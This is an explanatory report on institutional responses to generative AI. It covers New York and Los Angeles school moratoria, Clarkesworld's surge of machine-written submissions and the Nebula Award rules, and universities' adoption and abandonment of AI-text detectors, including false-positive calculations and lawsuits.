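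Parents signed petitions, and advocates asked for a two-year moratorium. On 2 September 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

| | January 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
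| What the city restricted | One website, on its own devices and networks | All software in which pupils use generative AI |
| Pupils | All | Up to eighth grade (about age 14), with limited use in high school |
| Teachers | Blocked as well | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it |
| Exceptions | Schools that asked for access | Pupils with disabilities and those learning English |
| Expiry | None announced | End of the 2026–27 school year |

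High schools can apply for five pilot programmes, which together may include up to 50,000 students. None of the programmes uses a general chatbot like ChatGPT, and a student may use a pilot tool for at most 45 minutes a week under a teacher's supervision. Every high school student must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong.

The reasons had changed since 2023. Mamdani spent much of his speech on companies that profit from schools and collect children's data, though Samuels repeated the old worry that pupils would skip the struggle through which they learn. In 2026 the city was mostly removing features from products it had bought, whereas in 2023 it had tried to keep out a website that pupils found for themselves. The city said it would switch off the AI in more than 38 of them, including a widely used reading tutor, and drop any product whose AI could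 not be switched off. Lincoln Restler, a city council member, said that the year before he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were talking to AI programs to learn to read.

This makes the second ban stronger than the first in lessons, because a district can refuse to buy a product, but it does no more about homework. When a reporter pointed out that pupils cheat with AI at home, Samuels said the district would support teachers and keep talking to parents, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). Asked about enforcement in classrooms, Mamdani said he trusted principals and teachers.

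The politics had changed too. In January 2023 a spokesperson confirmed the block after reporters asked, whereas in 2026 Mayor Mamdani presented the moratorium himself, alongside state and city legislators. One of them, State Senator Jabari Brisport, recalled that New York had banned phones in schools only after more than a decade of evidence of harm, and was glad not to wait that long again. Opposition to classroom technology also crosses party lines. Mamdani is a democratic socialist, and Klein (2026) reported in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Utah's Republican legislature passed a law the same year barring schools from grading with AI. President Trump has meanwhile promoted AI in schools.

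Los Angeles announced its moratorium hours after New York, covering an estimated 378,000 students of all ages. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship. K-12 Dive reported that the restriction lasts for the school year while the district reviews how classes use AI and what safeguards they need. The district gave nearly the same reason in December 2022. The restriction applies to district laptops and tablets, and to personal devices only when a student is signed in to a district account.

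Filtering out generative AI has become harder since 2022 because it is now built into ordinary software. Google puts a generated summary above its search results, and Los Angeles told students not to interact with it. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says the technology is "hard to disentangle" from other software (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein, 2026). He thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean they are turning off chatbots and tools that write students' essays or solve their maths problems.

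Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs an education non-profit, called New York's moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction" and warned that richer children would learn to use AI at home while poorer ones would not. *New York City Blocks ChatGPT at Schools. Should Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2023) quotes an assessment researcher using the same phrase about the January 2023 block. The phrase fits that earlier decision better, because in 2026 New York had published guidance, collected comments for six weeks, set an end date and asked a group of parents, teachers, students and officials to report by April 2027. Los Angeles's block was closer to an improvised rule. The school board had created a committee in June to recommend a policy, and staff announced the block at the committee's first meeting, surprising the board members on it (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

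More bans may follow. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago, which had not blocked ChatGPT in 2023, were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

### What the studies of learning support

Mamdani told reporters that he had "yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research the companies had sponsored.

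He had good reason to distrust the favourable research, though sponsorship is only one of its problems. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) reports on 39 papers that pool earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious errors. One of the pooled studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions. Some cited papers on generative AI supposedly published before the public had access to it. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of the calls for papers in the field specifically invited research on benefits.

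Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford applied a stricter test in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). From a repository of 1,686 papers, they kept 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, mostly experiments that randomly assigned people to use AI or not. Of these, 42 concern students' own use. A language model did the first round of sorting, so they may have missed some. Most of the studies took place in universities. The previous edition, by Fesler, Martinez and colleagues (2026), was the one available when New York decided, and it included no studies of pupils' use of AI in American schools. The November update added five.

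One of those five is a small exception to Mamdani's claim. Researchers added an AI tutor to a maths program for American middle school pupils. The pupils did better on what they had practised, but only if the program made them answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. The researchers found no significant overall gain on a later test.

Across the 52 studies, students tended to learn more when AI explained things to them than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic, some with AI and some with ordinary sources. Those with AI knew more afterwards and still did a week later. The gains lasted better for students who mainly asked it for explanations than for those who had it draft their essays. But students chose for themselves how to use it, and those who wanted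 explanations may already have been keener. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that nearly all the promising uses came with caveats.

Another study in the review comes close to measuring what schools feared in January 2023. It used data from an online maths platform where some problems were text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, and others depended on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and on supervised tests they did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones. Pupils can use a chatbot this way on a phone, so neither of New York's bans would have prevented it.

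The evidence supports some parts of New York's policy better than others. Age probably matters, since Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reports that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skill the child is developing. But the Stanford findings give no reason to draw the line at the end of eighth grade in particular, and how children use AI seems to matter at least as much as their age.

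The policy's treatment of teachers is harder to defend. New York still lets them plan lessons with AI, and an English study found that this saved time and detected no loss in the quality of the plans. In a Turkish experiment, however, secondary teachers who received an AI tool used it mainly to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their pupils became less motivated, even though nobody had told the pupils about the tool, and test scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. If the policy is meant to protect learning, it should scrutinize lesson planning with AI as closely as it does AI reading tutors.

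Mamdani has promised to extend or amend the moratorium depending on its results, but these will be difficult to measure. The moratorium covers every pupil through eighth grade, so the city can't compare them with similar pupils of its own who kept the tools. The high school pilots could provide a comparison, but schools apply to join them, and those that apply may differ from those that don't. New York City Public Schools describes its plan for evaluating the pilots as "limited".

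## February 2023: Clarkesworld and other fiction magazines face machine-written submissions

On 20 February 2023 Clarkesworld, an American science fiction magazine, stopped accepting submissions because chatbots had written so many of them. It already had a rule against generated stories, according to *Sci-fi magazine Clarkesworld flooded with AI-generated work* (2024), a repost of a newspaper report from that week. Unlike a teacher, the editor of a fiction magazine that takes stories from strangers doesn't know who will submit work or roughly how much to expect.

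### An open magazine that pays

Neil Clarke ran an online bookshop before he started Clarkesworld with two colleagues in 2006. Established authors told them at the time that online publishing was "for newbies" (Liptak, 2026, *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*). The magazine has since won several Hugo Awards, one of the field's main honours, but it still takes stories from unknown writers, and anyone can submit at any time. Its staff read these submissions, called the slush pile, and pass a small part of them to a second round. In early 2023 the magazine received about 1,100 stories in a typical month, according to Quartz. An issue has room for six to eight, according to Duotrope's *Clarkesworld*.

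Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, which Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, thought important for understanding the machine-written submissions. A 5,000-word story earns $600. That is modest pay for two months of writing, but attractive to someone who has just learned that a chatbot can produce a story in a few minutes.

Many people learned this from websites and videos about making money at home. Good e-Reader describes a site that listed nearly two dozen places to sell writing, including Clarkesworld and its older competitor Asimov's Science Fiction, with their pay rates and submission instructions. Clarke told Fortune (2023) that the machine-written stories were "not skillfully written submissions" and that their senders had no hope of selling him one. But a sender who spends five minutes on a story loses almost nothing when an editor rejects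 it, and can try the next magazine on the list.

In *A Concerning Trend*, a blog post of 15 February, Clarke (2023) described a slow rise in plagiarism that began at the start of the pandemic, before the machine-written submissions. Some people put their own names on published stories, and later ones first used software to replace words with synonyms. One submission from 2021 was a mangled version of a story that a magazine had printed in 1956. Clarke banned the people he caught, and some complained that they really needed the money.

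### The numbers

Press reports of the closure mixed several of Clarke's figures, which count different things.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Fewer than 25 a month | People banned, for plagiarism or generated text |
| December 2022 | 50 | The same |
| January 2023 | Just under 120 | The same |
| 1 to 15 February 2023 | 38% | Share of the month's submissions that led to a ban |
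| 1 to 20 February 2023 | 500 and 700 | Machine-written and legitimate submissions |

Fast Company Middle East (2023) reported the monthly ban figures from a graph that Clarke published. According to MetaStellar (2023), he had to remind readers that the graph showed "just the number of bans", not submissions. The last row comes from his interview with the broadcaster NPR, which RallyPoint quotes.

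The 500 machine-written stories made up 42% of the 1,200 submissions, fairly close to the 38% of five days earlier. The 700 legitimate stories had arrived in under 20 days, a pace that would have brought about 1,000 by the end of the month, close to normal. So people were submitting their own stories much as before, and the machine-written ones added to the total. Clarke expected twice the usual total by the end of February. His forecast assumes that submissions would keep arriving faster, since at the average rate up to the 20th the month would have ended with about 1,700.

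All of these counts depend on Clarke's ability to recognise a generated story. He would not explain how he did it, because he did not want to help the senders and because some of the patterns he saw, such as the regions the stories came from, could have cast suspicion on honest authors. The true number may have been higher, since he had no doubt that he had rejected some generated stories without identifying them, or had not penalised their senders because he was unsure.

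### What closing did that the ban could not

More than 50 submissions arrived before noon on 20 February, compared with about 40 on a normal full day. Clarke closed the form. He told Kotaku (2023) that he made the decision "in the spur of the moment", and that he could either "play whack-a-mole all day" or work on the legitimate stories.

Stack Overflow's moderators had to study a wrong answer to find the fault in it, but Clarke found it simple to reject machine-written stories and ban the people who sent them. His problem was that he could not control how many more would come. His written ban worked on one person at a time, after somebody had opened that person's story, and new people kept following the same advice. Most of them had probably not read the guidelines or did not care about them. Closing the submission form stopped them all without anyone having to identify machine-written stories,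 and left the staff with 700 stories by people.

Closing submissions also shut out every honest writer, so the closure couldn't last long. Clarke told MetaStellar that the magazine doesn't keep many accepted stories in stock, and that he would probably try to reopen within a month, after changing the submission software. He fully expected to have to close again, but thought that even a failed attempt would give him some data.

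### The alternatives and whom they would shut out

Many of the people who gave Clarke advice suggested software to detect machine-written text. He thought these detectors too often flagged human writing and missed machine writing, and that they cost more than any short-fiction magazine could afford. One company that sold detection also sold authors a tool to evade it.

On Twitter he also ruled out charging a fee for each submission, because it would exclude too many legitimate authors, and going back to paper, because it was impractical for the magazine. Either might well have reduced the spam, since a three-dollar fee or a trip to the post office would discourage people from submitting a story that took five minutes to produce and would not sell. But a beginner may send a story to ten magazines before one buys it. Three dollars also means more to a writer in Lagos than to one in Boston,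 and the writer in Lagos may not have a card that an American website accepts. Overseas postage would cost even more. Beginners and overseas writers send in a large share of the magazine's submissions. In 2025 Clarkesworld received stories from 133 countries, and nearly 40% came from outside the United States, according to Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*.

Editors can also avoid nearly all the spam by inviting stories or reading only authors they already know, but this shuts out everyone who has not yet published. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* quotes a press report that called the magazine one of the few paying publishers open to new writers, so they would have lost out too. Clarke thought other editors might block people who hide their location, or refuse whole regions as banks sometimes do. He worried that these measures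 would raise barriers for new and international authors, and wrote that "Short fiction needs these people."

Clarke's later figures are a good argument against regional bans. The first waves of generated stories came mainly from outside the United States. By 2025 he found that suspicious submissions were more likely to come from the United States than from most other countries, and he called it the main producer of "slop". A magazine that had banned the regions sending the most generated stories in February 2023 would have permanently shut out honest writers there and missed most of the later generated submissions.

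### Reopening

Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with a process that Clarke described publicly two years later. An automated check, which he wrote and keeps adjusting, sorts each story into one of two queues. The staff read the ordinary queue, and Clarke alone reads the suspicious one. If he is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised, he bans the sender. If he is "only 99% convinced", he rejects the story and marks the author for closer scrutiny next time. Stories that the software misjudged go back to the ordinary queue, and the magazine has bought and published some of them.

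The software may well be no better than the detectors Clarke had turned down, so he assumes that any story it flags may be innocent and doesn't let it reject anything. A mistake usually delays the author's story by a few hours to a couple of weeks, whereas the same mistake by a detector with the power to reject would lose the author a sale. Clarke compares the arrangement to a pressure valve because it keeps a surge of submissions away from the staff, and he says it has got the magazine through surges much worse than the one that closed it. It also creates a substantial amount of extra work for him, which has interrupted a project to take stories in other languages.

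Authors must now tick a box stating that they did not use AI to create the story or to help them create it. The magazine can ban anyone who makes a false statement and withdraw the confidentiality it otherwise promises, which presumably lets Clarke warn other editors. The guidelines rule out stories that anyone has "translated, written, developed, or assisted" with such tools, and authors must confirm this again in the contract if their story is accepted. These rules are stricter than MathOverflow's, which allow chatbot translations. By May 2025 Clarke had banned thousands of people.

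In 2025 the magazine received 14,805 submissions, not counting those that led to bans. That is about 1,230 a month, some 130 more than in 2024. Clarke's monthly count of suspicious stories that fell short of a ban also rose by about 130, so the number that raised no suspicion stayed about the same. He thinks many of the suspicious stories are partly generated or machine-translated, and none had a chance of reaching the second round. In all, 179 stories reached that round.

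Clarke reports no sign that false positives have affected which stories he buys, but he might not see one, because a writer he wrongly suspects with 99% confidence gets an ordinary rejection and has no reason to appeal. He says such stories would have failed anyway, but that is his own judgement of stories he already distrusts. The opposite mistake is just as hard to count, because a good story that a model helped to write would look like any other good story. In February 2026, Schneier on Security described Clarkesworld's method as workable but added that nobody knows how long it will last.

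### Asimov's, F&SF and the magazines with short windows

Clarke asked other editors in February 2023 and found that his situation was "by no means unique". Magazines that were always open and paid well were affected most, while those with low rates or short reading periods were affected less. Asimov's was also on the money-making lists. Its editor, Sheila Williams, told The New York Times that several of the generated stories she had received were titled "The Last Hope". The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction, founded in 1949, temporarily closed its online submissions a few months after Clarkesworld for the same reason, according to Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press looking back after three years. It recalls that many other publishers, including Wildhouse, then closed without giving a reopening date or announced that they would not take generated or AI-assisted manuscripts.

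Short reading periods seemed to offer magazines some protection, but Clarke predicted that it would not last. Uncanny Magazine, which opens only for limited periods, later received 2,800 stories between 25 August and 8 September, more than Clarkesworld gets in two months. Its editors said AI was a big reason for the number and called all of the stories written or edited with it "complete trash". A limited window still helps staff plan, because they know when submissions will end. Submissions have apparently not eased since. IFWG Publishing's *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (November 2026) reported a rise over recent months, though the publisher gave no count and wrote that it needed no statistics to see it.

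### The Nebula Awards change their rule in a day

Magazines had mostly agreed to refuse generated fiction by the time the field's awards took up the question. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) gives the Nebula Awards, and its members nominate and vote. On 19 December 2025, after nominations had begun, its president, Kate Ristau, announced new rules in SFWA's *On the Nebula Awards Rules for Our Current Nominations Cycle* (2025). Works written wholly by a language model could not compete. Authors who had used one at any point while writing had to disclose it after accepting a nomination, and the ballot would describe how they had used it. The vice-president, Anthony Eichenlaub, gave "Trust the voters" as the thinking behind that year's revisions.

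Many members read this as permission to compete with partly generated work, and Jason Sanford, who reports on the field, described their outrage. The board voted twice more that day. *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) gives the old and new wording, which made works written "either wholly or partially" by a language model ineligible. Authors still had to disclose any use, and disclosure would now disqualify the work. Three days later the board apologised for both its approach and its wording. SFWA wrote that the board had wanted to inform voters but had "actually made things worse".

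The first version was a disclosure rule much like those of the scientific journals. It failed because SFWA's members wanted no generated prose on their ballot, even if it was disclosed. The second version is still written as a disclosure rule, but it works as a ban that relies on authors reporting themselves. SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules* also commit the board to make every attempt not to change the rules while nominations are open, though they allow that a change may be unavoidable.

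Taken literally, "at any point during the writing process" covers an author who asked a chatbot about the moons of Saturn. The writer Erin Underwood argued in an open letter that some uses should not affect eligibility, and Friedman (2025) feared that people who disliked a winner would accuse its author of using a model. In February 2026 SFWA's *Advocacy Corner* (2026) gave examples of what the rule forbids and allows. A work is disqualified if a model drafts any of its language, changes the tone of a passage or rewrites it for consistency. Spellcheckers, rule-based editing software and database searches are generally acceptable. The examples don't include asking a chatbot for plot ideas, so the literal rule presumably forbids it. SFWA concedes that nobody can determine perfectly whether an author used a model and says it supports authors' good-faith statements. Authors can appeal to a rules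 committee and then to the board.

The Hugo Awards, which members of the annual World Science Fiction Convention vote on, have moved more slowly. In summer 2025 the convention's business meeting sent a resolution on generative AI to a committee to work on its wording, according to Seattle Worldcon 2025's *Business Meeting Agenda and Recaps*. The next year's administrators ruled on word counts, earlier publication and a novel that most of its nominators had taken for a novella, but none of the category notes in LAcon V's *2026 Hugo Administrators’ Report* (2026) concerns AI.

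Not all editors outside the field object to machine-written fiction. The autumn 2026 issue of Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, was about how fiction imagines AI, and Clarkesworld complained that the journal had knowingly published generated fiction in it. In a post quoted in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making* (Felapton, 2026), Clarkesworld wrote that this was Daedalus's problem, but that the journal had also generated a biography of the supposed author that mentioned Clarkesworld, Strange Horizons and The Dark. Clarke had spent part of 2025 on a similar complaint. For more than a month that spring, Google's generated search summaries described Clarkesworld to American users as a publisher of AI-generated stories.

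## Spring and summer 2023: universities adopt detection software, and some switch it off

Neil Clarke could decline to use detectors at Clarkesworld partly because he could reject a story without proving that AI wrote it. A university needs proof to punish a student for using ChatGPT, but the bans of early 2023 did not include a way to get it. Plagiarism software could not provide that proof because a newly generated essay usually has no source to find.

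Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, began offering AI writing detection. Its chief executive said educators had told the company that accurate detection was "their first priority right now", according to eSchool News' *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities for Educators and Institutions* (2023).

### How a score becomes a verdict

Some detectors are classifiers, which are programs trained to tell texts by people from texts by language models. Others measure perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Text from a language model usually has lower perplexity than a person's writing, because models tend to choose words that are likely to come next. According to Epoch AI, the detector Pangram is a classifier, while GPTZero looks at perplexity and how much it varies across the text.

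Either method produces a score, say from 0 to 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. An essay that scores 0.8 counts as generated if the threshold is 0.7 and as human if it is 0.9. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly marks as generated, but lets more generated essays through. Jabarian and Imas (2025) note in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that companies set their own thresholds and don't disclose them. A university that relies on the default verdict therefore lets the company decide how many false accusations are acceptable.

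### OpenAI's classifier

On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a free detector trained on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by a language model. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that on a difficult set of English texts, the detector flagged 26% of the AI-generated texts and 9% of the human-written ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated. At those rates, the classifier would flag 26 of them, along with 81 of the 900 that students wrote, so about three-quarters of the accused would be innocent. Ordinary essays may have been easier to classify than OpenAI's test set, but OpenAI advised against using the classifier as "a primary decision-making tool".

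It also listed cases where the program was unreliable, such as texts that were under 1,000 characters or not in English. Another example was a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which looks the same whoever writes it. Schoolwork has a milder form of this problem, because thirty pupils who summarise the same chapter will write many of the same sentences.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy". By then Turnitin's detector had checked 65 million essays in three months, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023).

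### Turnitin turns its detector on

In February, Turnitin (2023) announced that its detector had caught 97% of text from ChatGPT and GPT-3 in its laboratory and wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100 human texts. On 4 April it added the detector to the plagiarism software that teachers already used. The detector's report showed how many sentences in a submission might be AI-generated.

Vanderbilt University (2023), in Tennessee, later complained that Turnitin had enabled the feature with less than 24 hours' notice, no way to switch it off and no explanation of how it worked. Chapman University's *Turnitin to release AI writing detection capabilities on April 4, 2023* (2023) had, however, told staff the launch date two weeks ahead. The lack of an off switch was a more serious fault than the short notice. A university would normally test software that could get students expelled, and consult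 its staff, before anyone used it, but Turnitin made the decision for its customers. Baylor University's *AI Detection Added to Turnitin* (2023) explained that Turnitin was activating the feature to give "an immediate response" to a perceived rise in generated assignments. The feature would be available until December, and students would not see the results.

On the day Turnitin's detector launched, Vanderbilt University's *Turnitin’s New AI Writing Detection (and what it means for your teaching)* (2023) told teachers that false positives were "an inevitability" and that they should treat the score as "a guideline, not a grading metric". According to EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*, Turnitin agreed that a flag is not proof.

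Turnitin's detector processed 38.5 million submissions in its first six weeks. It flagged just under a tenth of them as at least 20% AI-generated and 3.5% as more than 80% AI-generated, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Turnitin also found that false positives were more common when the detector marked less than 20% of a submission, and it added an asterisk to those scores. Teachers were already acting on the detector's results by then.

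### Essays by people writing in a second language

The best-known evidence against detectors appeared the same month. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all of them. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

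The researchers suggested that detectors flagged these essays because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which gives their prose low perplexity, meaning that its words are easy to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the average share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This test was imperfect because ChatGPT had chosen some of the words in the revised essays. A separate comparison avoided this problem by using 1,574 accepted papers that had been submitted to a machine-learning conference before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts from countries where English is not the native language were also more predictable than the rest.

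Stack Overflow's owner relied on research of this kind in May when it told moderators to stop using detectors. But Liang and colleagues did not test Turnitin's detector, and they acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the seven detectors they tested relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups of writers also differed in age and had answered different questions, so language may not explain the whole gap. Jabarian and Imas dismiss older independent detector tests in general as out of date.

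Later results on journal letters suggest that the problem has changed. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, describe a comparison of letters to a dermatology journal from writers in three Asian countries and the United States. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human, according to Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*. After a chatbot had polished the letters to make them more readable, detectors marked 75% to 85% as AI-generated, whatever the writers' language background. Du and Koga object that an American address doesn't reliably identify a native English speaker. Published letters by doctors are also quite different from first-year students' essays.

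Even so, people who write in a second language have the most reason to ask for such polishing. Whether a detector is wrong to flag a polished letter depends on the rule in force. Palmer (2026) reports in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* that academics still have no consensus on what separates acceptable help from dishonesty.

### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's detector on 16 August 2023. It cited secrecy about how the detector worked, bias against non-native writers, and press reports of false accusations at other universities. It also calculated that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it sent to Turnitin in 2022.

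This treats all 75,000 papers as human-written, which is reasonable for a year in which ChatGPT existed for only a month. But a disciplinary panel needs to know how likely it is that a flagged student is innocent, which depends on how many students cheat.

If 10% of the 75,000 papers are AI-generated and the detector catches 85% of those, it flags 6,375 of the 7,500 generated papers. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 675 of the 67,500 human-written papers, so about one flag in ten is wrong. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

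| Assumed share of papers generated | Assumed false positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 6,375 | 675 | About 10% |
| 10% | 4% | 6,375 | 2,700 | About 30% |
| 2% | 1% | 1,275 | 735 | About 37% |

The detector is as good in the last row as in the first, but more than a third of its flags are wrong because fewer students cheat. A flag is therefore less reliable in a more honest class, and teachers don't know how honest their class is.

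None of these inputs was measured on Vanderbilt's students. The 10% is close to the 9% rate of AI cheating that a study in Science reported for spring 2024. The philosopher Kumar (2026) cites that study in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It* and suspects that the rate has since risen. The 10% is also close to the share of papers in which Turnitin found substantial AI writing, but that share includes false positives. The 85% allows for more misses than Turnitin found in its laboratory. The 4% matches a rate that the website AcademicJobs gives for single sentences flagged by Turnitin, and the rate for whole papers may differ.

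Turnitin also said that it flagged text only when it was "98 percent sure". The share of flags that are wrong depends on the share of papers that are generated as well as on the software, so no detector can promise that only two flags in 100 will be wrong in every class, though a teacher could easily read Turnitin's figure that way.

### More universities switch it off

The University of Waterloo, in Canada, dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025. The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias and the price in US dollars. In Waterloo's own tests, the detector more than once rated human writing as 100% AI-generated.

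Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), a memo to instructors, repeats Vanderbilt's calculation for 148,547 pieces of work from autumn 2024 and gets about 1,485 false flags. That figure is too high, because the calculation treats all the work as human-written and some of it was certainly generated by AI. The memo's evidence from hearings is better. From 2023 to 2025, 33% of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector's result as evidence.

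The boards found the cases against a third of the accused unproven, which doesn't establish that those students were innocent. Each of them still went through a hearing over a score they couldn't see before the instructor did. Davis describes growing distress and anger among students, and says the university will continue to forbid cases that rest on a detector alone.

The memo names six other large American universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that had banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases. By August 2026 at least a dozen universities had disabled AI detection, according to Columbia University's *aiX Weekly* (2026). Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) quotes a statement from Yale's teaching centre, which said it wanted to avoid a "cat and mouse game".

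Some of the later withdrawals had little to do with accuracy. Southampton, in England, declined to renew its Turnitin contract over the alleged use of students' work to train AI, which Turnitin denies (Times Higher Education, *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI*, 2026). Arcadia University cited new contract terms in *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026). Other colleges were still adding detectors that autumn. *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (Sharkey, 2026) finds that colleges increasingly connect Turnitin and Pangram to the software students use to submit their work.

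### What the judges objected to

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, handed in a history essay in November 2024 after working on it with a tutor. Turnitin rated it 100% AI-generated. His professor, who also thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other student, gave it a zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. The university's integrity officer found against him and then rejected his appeal.

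In January 2026 a state judge ordered the university to clear Newby's record, finding that Adelphi had broken its own rules (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The officer had ignored the two other detectors and had ruled on an appeal against his own decision. Newby had also not had the adviser that the student code promised him. The professor had weakened the case by emailing Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own conclusion, and by encouraging him to contest the finding.

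The judge did not decide whether Turnitin is accurate. Adelphi's code required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that guilt must be more likely than innocence. If nine in ten flags are right, a flag alone could meet that standard, and a university of Vanderbilt's size could still find hundreds of innocent students guilty each year. A fair hearing protects those students only if it can uncover evidence other than the detector's score.

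Newby's only penalty was a plagiarism workshop, although a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. His family spent a six-figure sum on the case, according to Newsday, and few students could afford that. Students in England and Wales can instead complain to an ombudsman. It upheld one complaint because the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university then cleared the student. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes another successful appeal, by an international student who had used the writing assistant Grammarly and thought the rules allowed it.

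Universities have won where they had other evidence and followed their procedures. The University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student, Haishan Yang, over alleged AI cheating on an exam. According to the law firm Steptoe, his answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. A federal court dismissed his suit in October 2025, finding that he had received detailed notice, an advocate and a chance to appeal. A state appeals court also upheld the expulsion (Brown, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, 2026). Steptoe contrasts the case with Newby's because Yang's professor did not rely on a detector, but GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists GPTZero among the evidence.

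GradPilot's tally of American cases had one clear win for a student, two for schools and three pending. One of the pending suits is by a student whom Yale suspended for a year. According to the law firm Archer Law, the suspension was for not being forthcoming during the investigation, not for cheating. No court in the tally had ruled that using a detector is itself unlawful. In Dubai, a court upheld a student's dismissal from a master's programme over an AI-written thesis in a case that involved fabricated references (Ali, 2026, *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*).

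### Newer detectors

Waterloo wrote in September 2025 that no product on the market could effectively identify generated text. That same month, Jabarian and Imas published results that suggest otherwise. They tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, blogs, novels and résumés, and on matching texts from four recent language models. On medium-length and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for generated text or the reverse. GPTZero and Originality.ai did less well but were far better than an older free detector. All three were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the economists' business school.

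Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide the highest false positive rate it will tolerate and then set the detector's threshold to match. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still catch generated text reliably. If the other assumptions in the Vanderbilt example stayed the same, a 0.5% rate would produce about 338 false flags, or one in twenty of all flags.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. The detectors missed some generated text. Zero errors in 495 passages is an excellent result, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human writing would still produce it about one time in twenty. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because each writer supplied five passages and these are not independent.

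Neither test included Turnitin or student essays, which are less polished than the prose of novelists and scientists. AcademicJobs describes a February 2026 study of 192 texts, some by students learning English, in which Turnitin classified about 61% correctly and Originality.ai about 69%. Both did badly on texts that mixed human and generated writing. These figures count both missed cheating and false accusations as errors, so they don't show how many honest students the tools would flag. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that results from published prose apply to coursework.

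### The case for keeping the score as one sign among several

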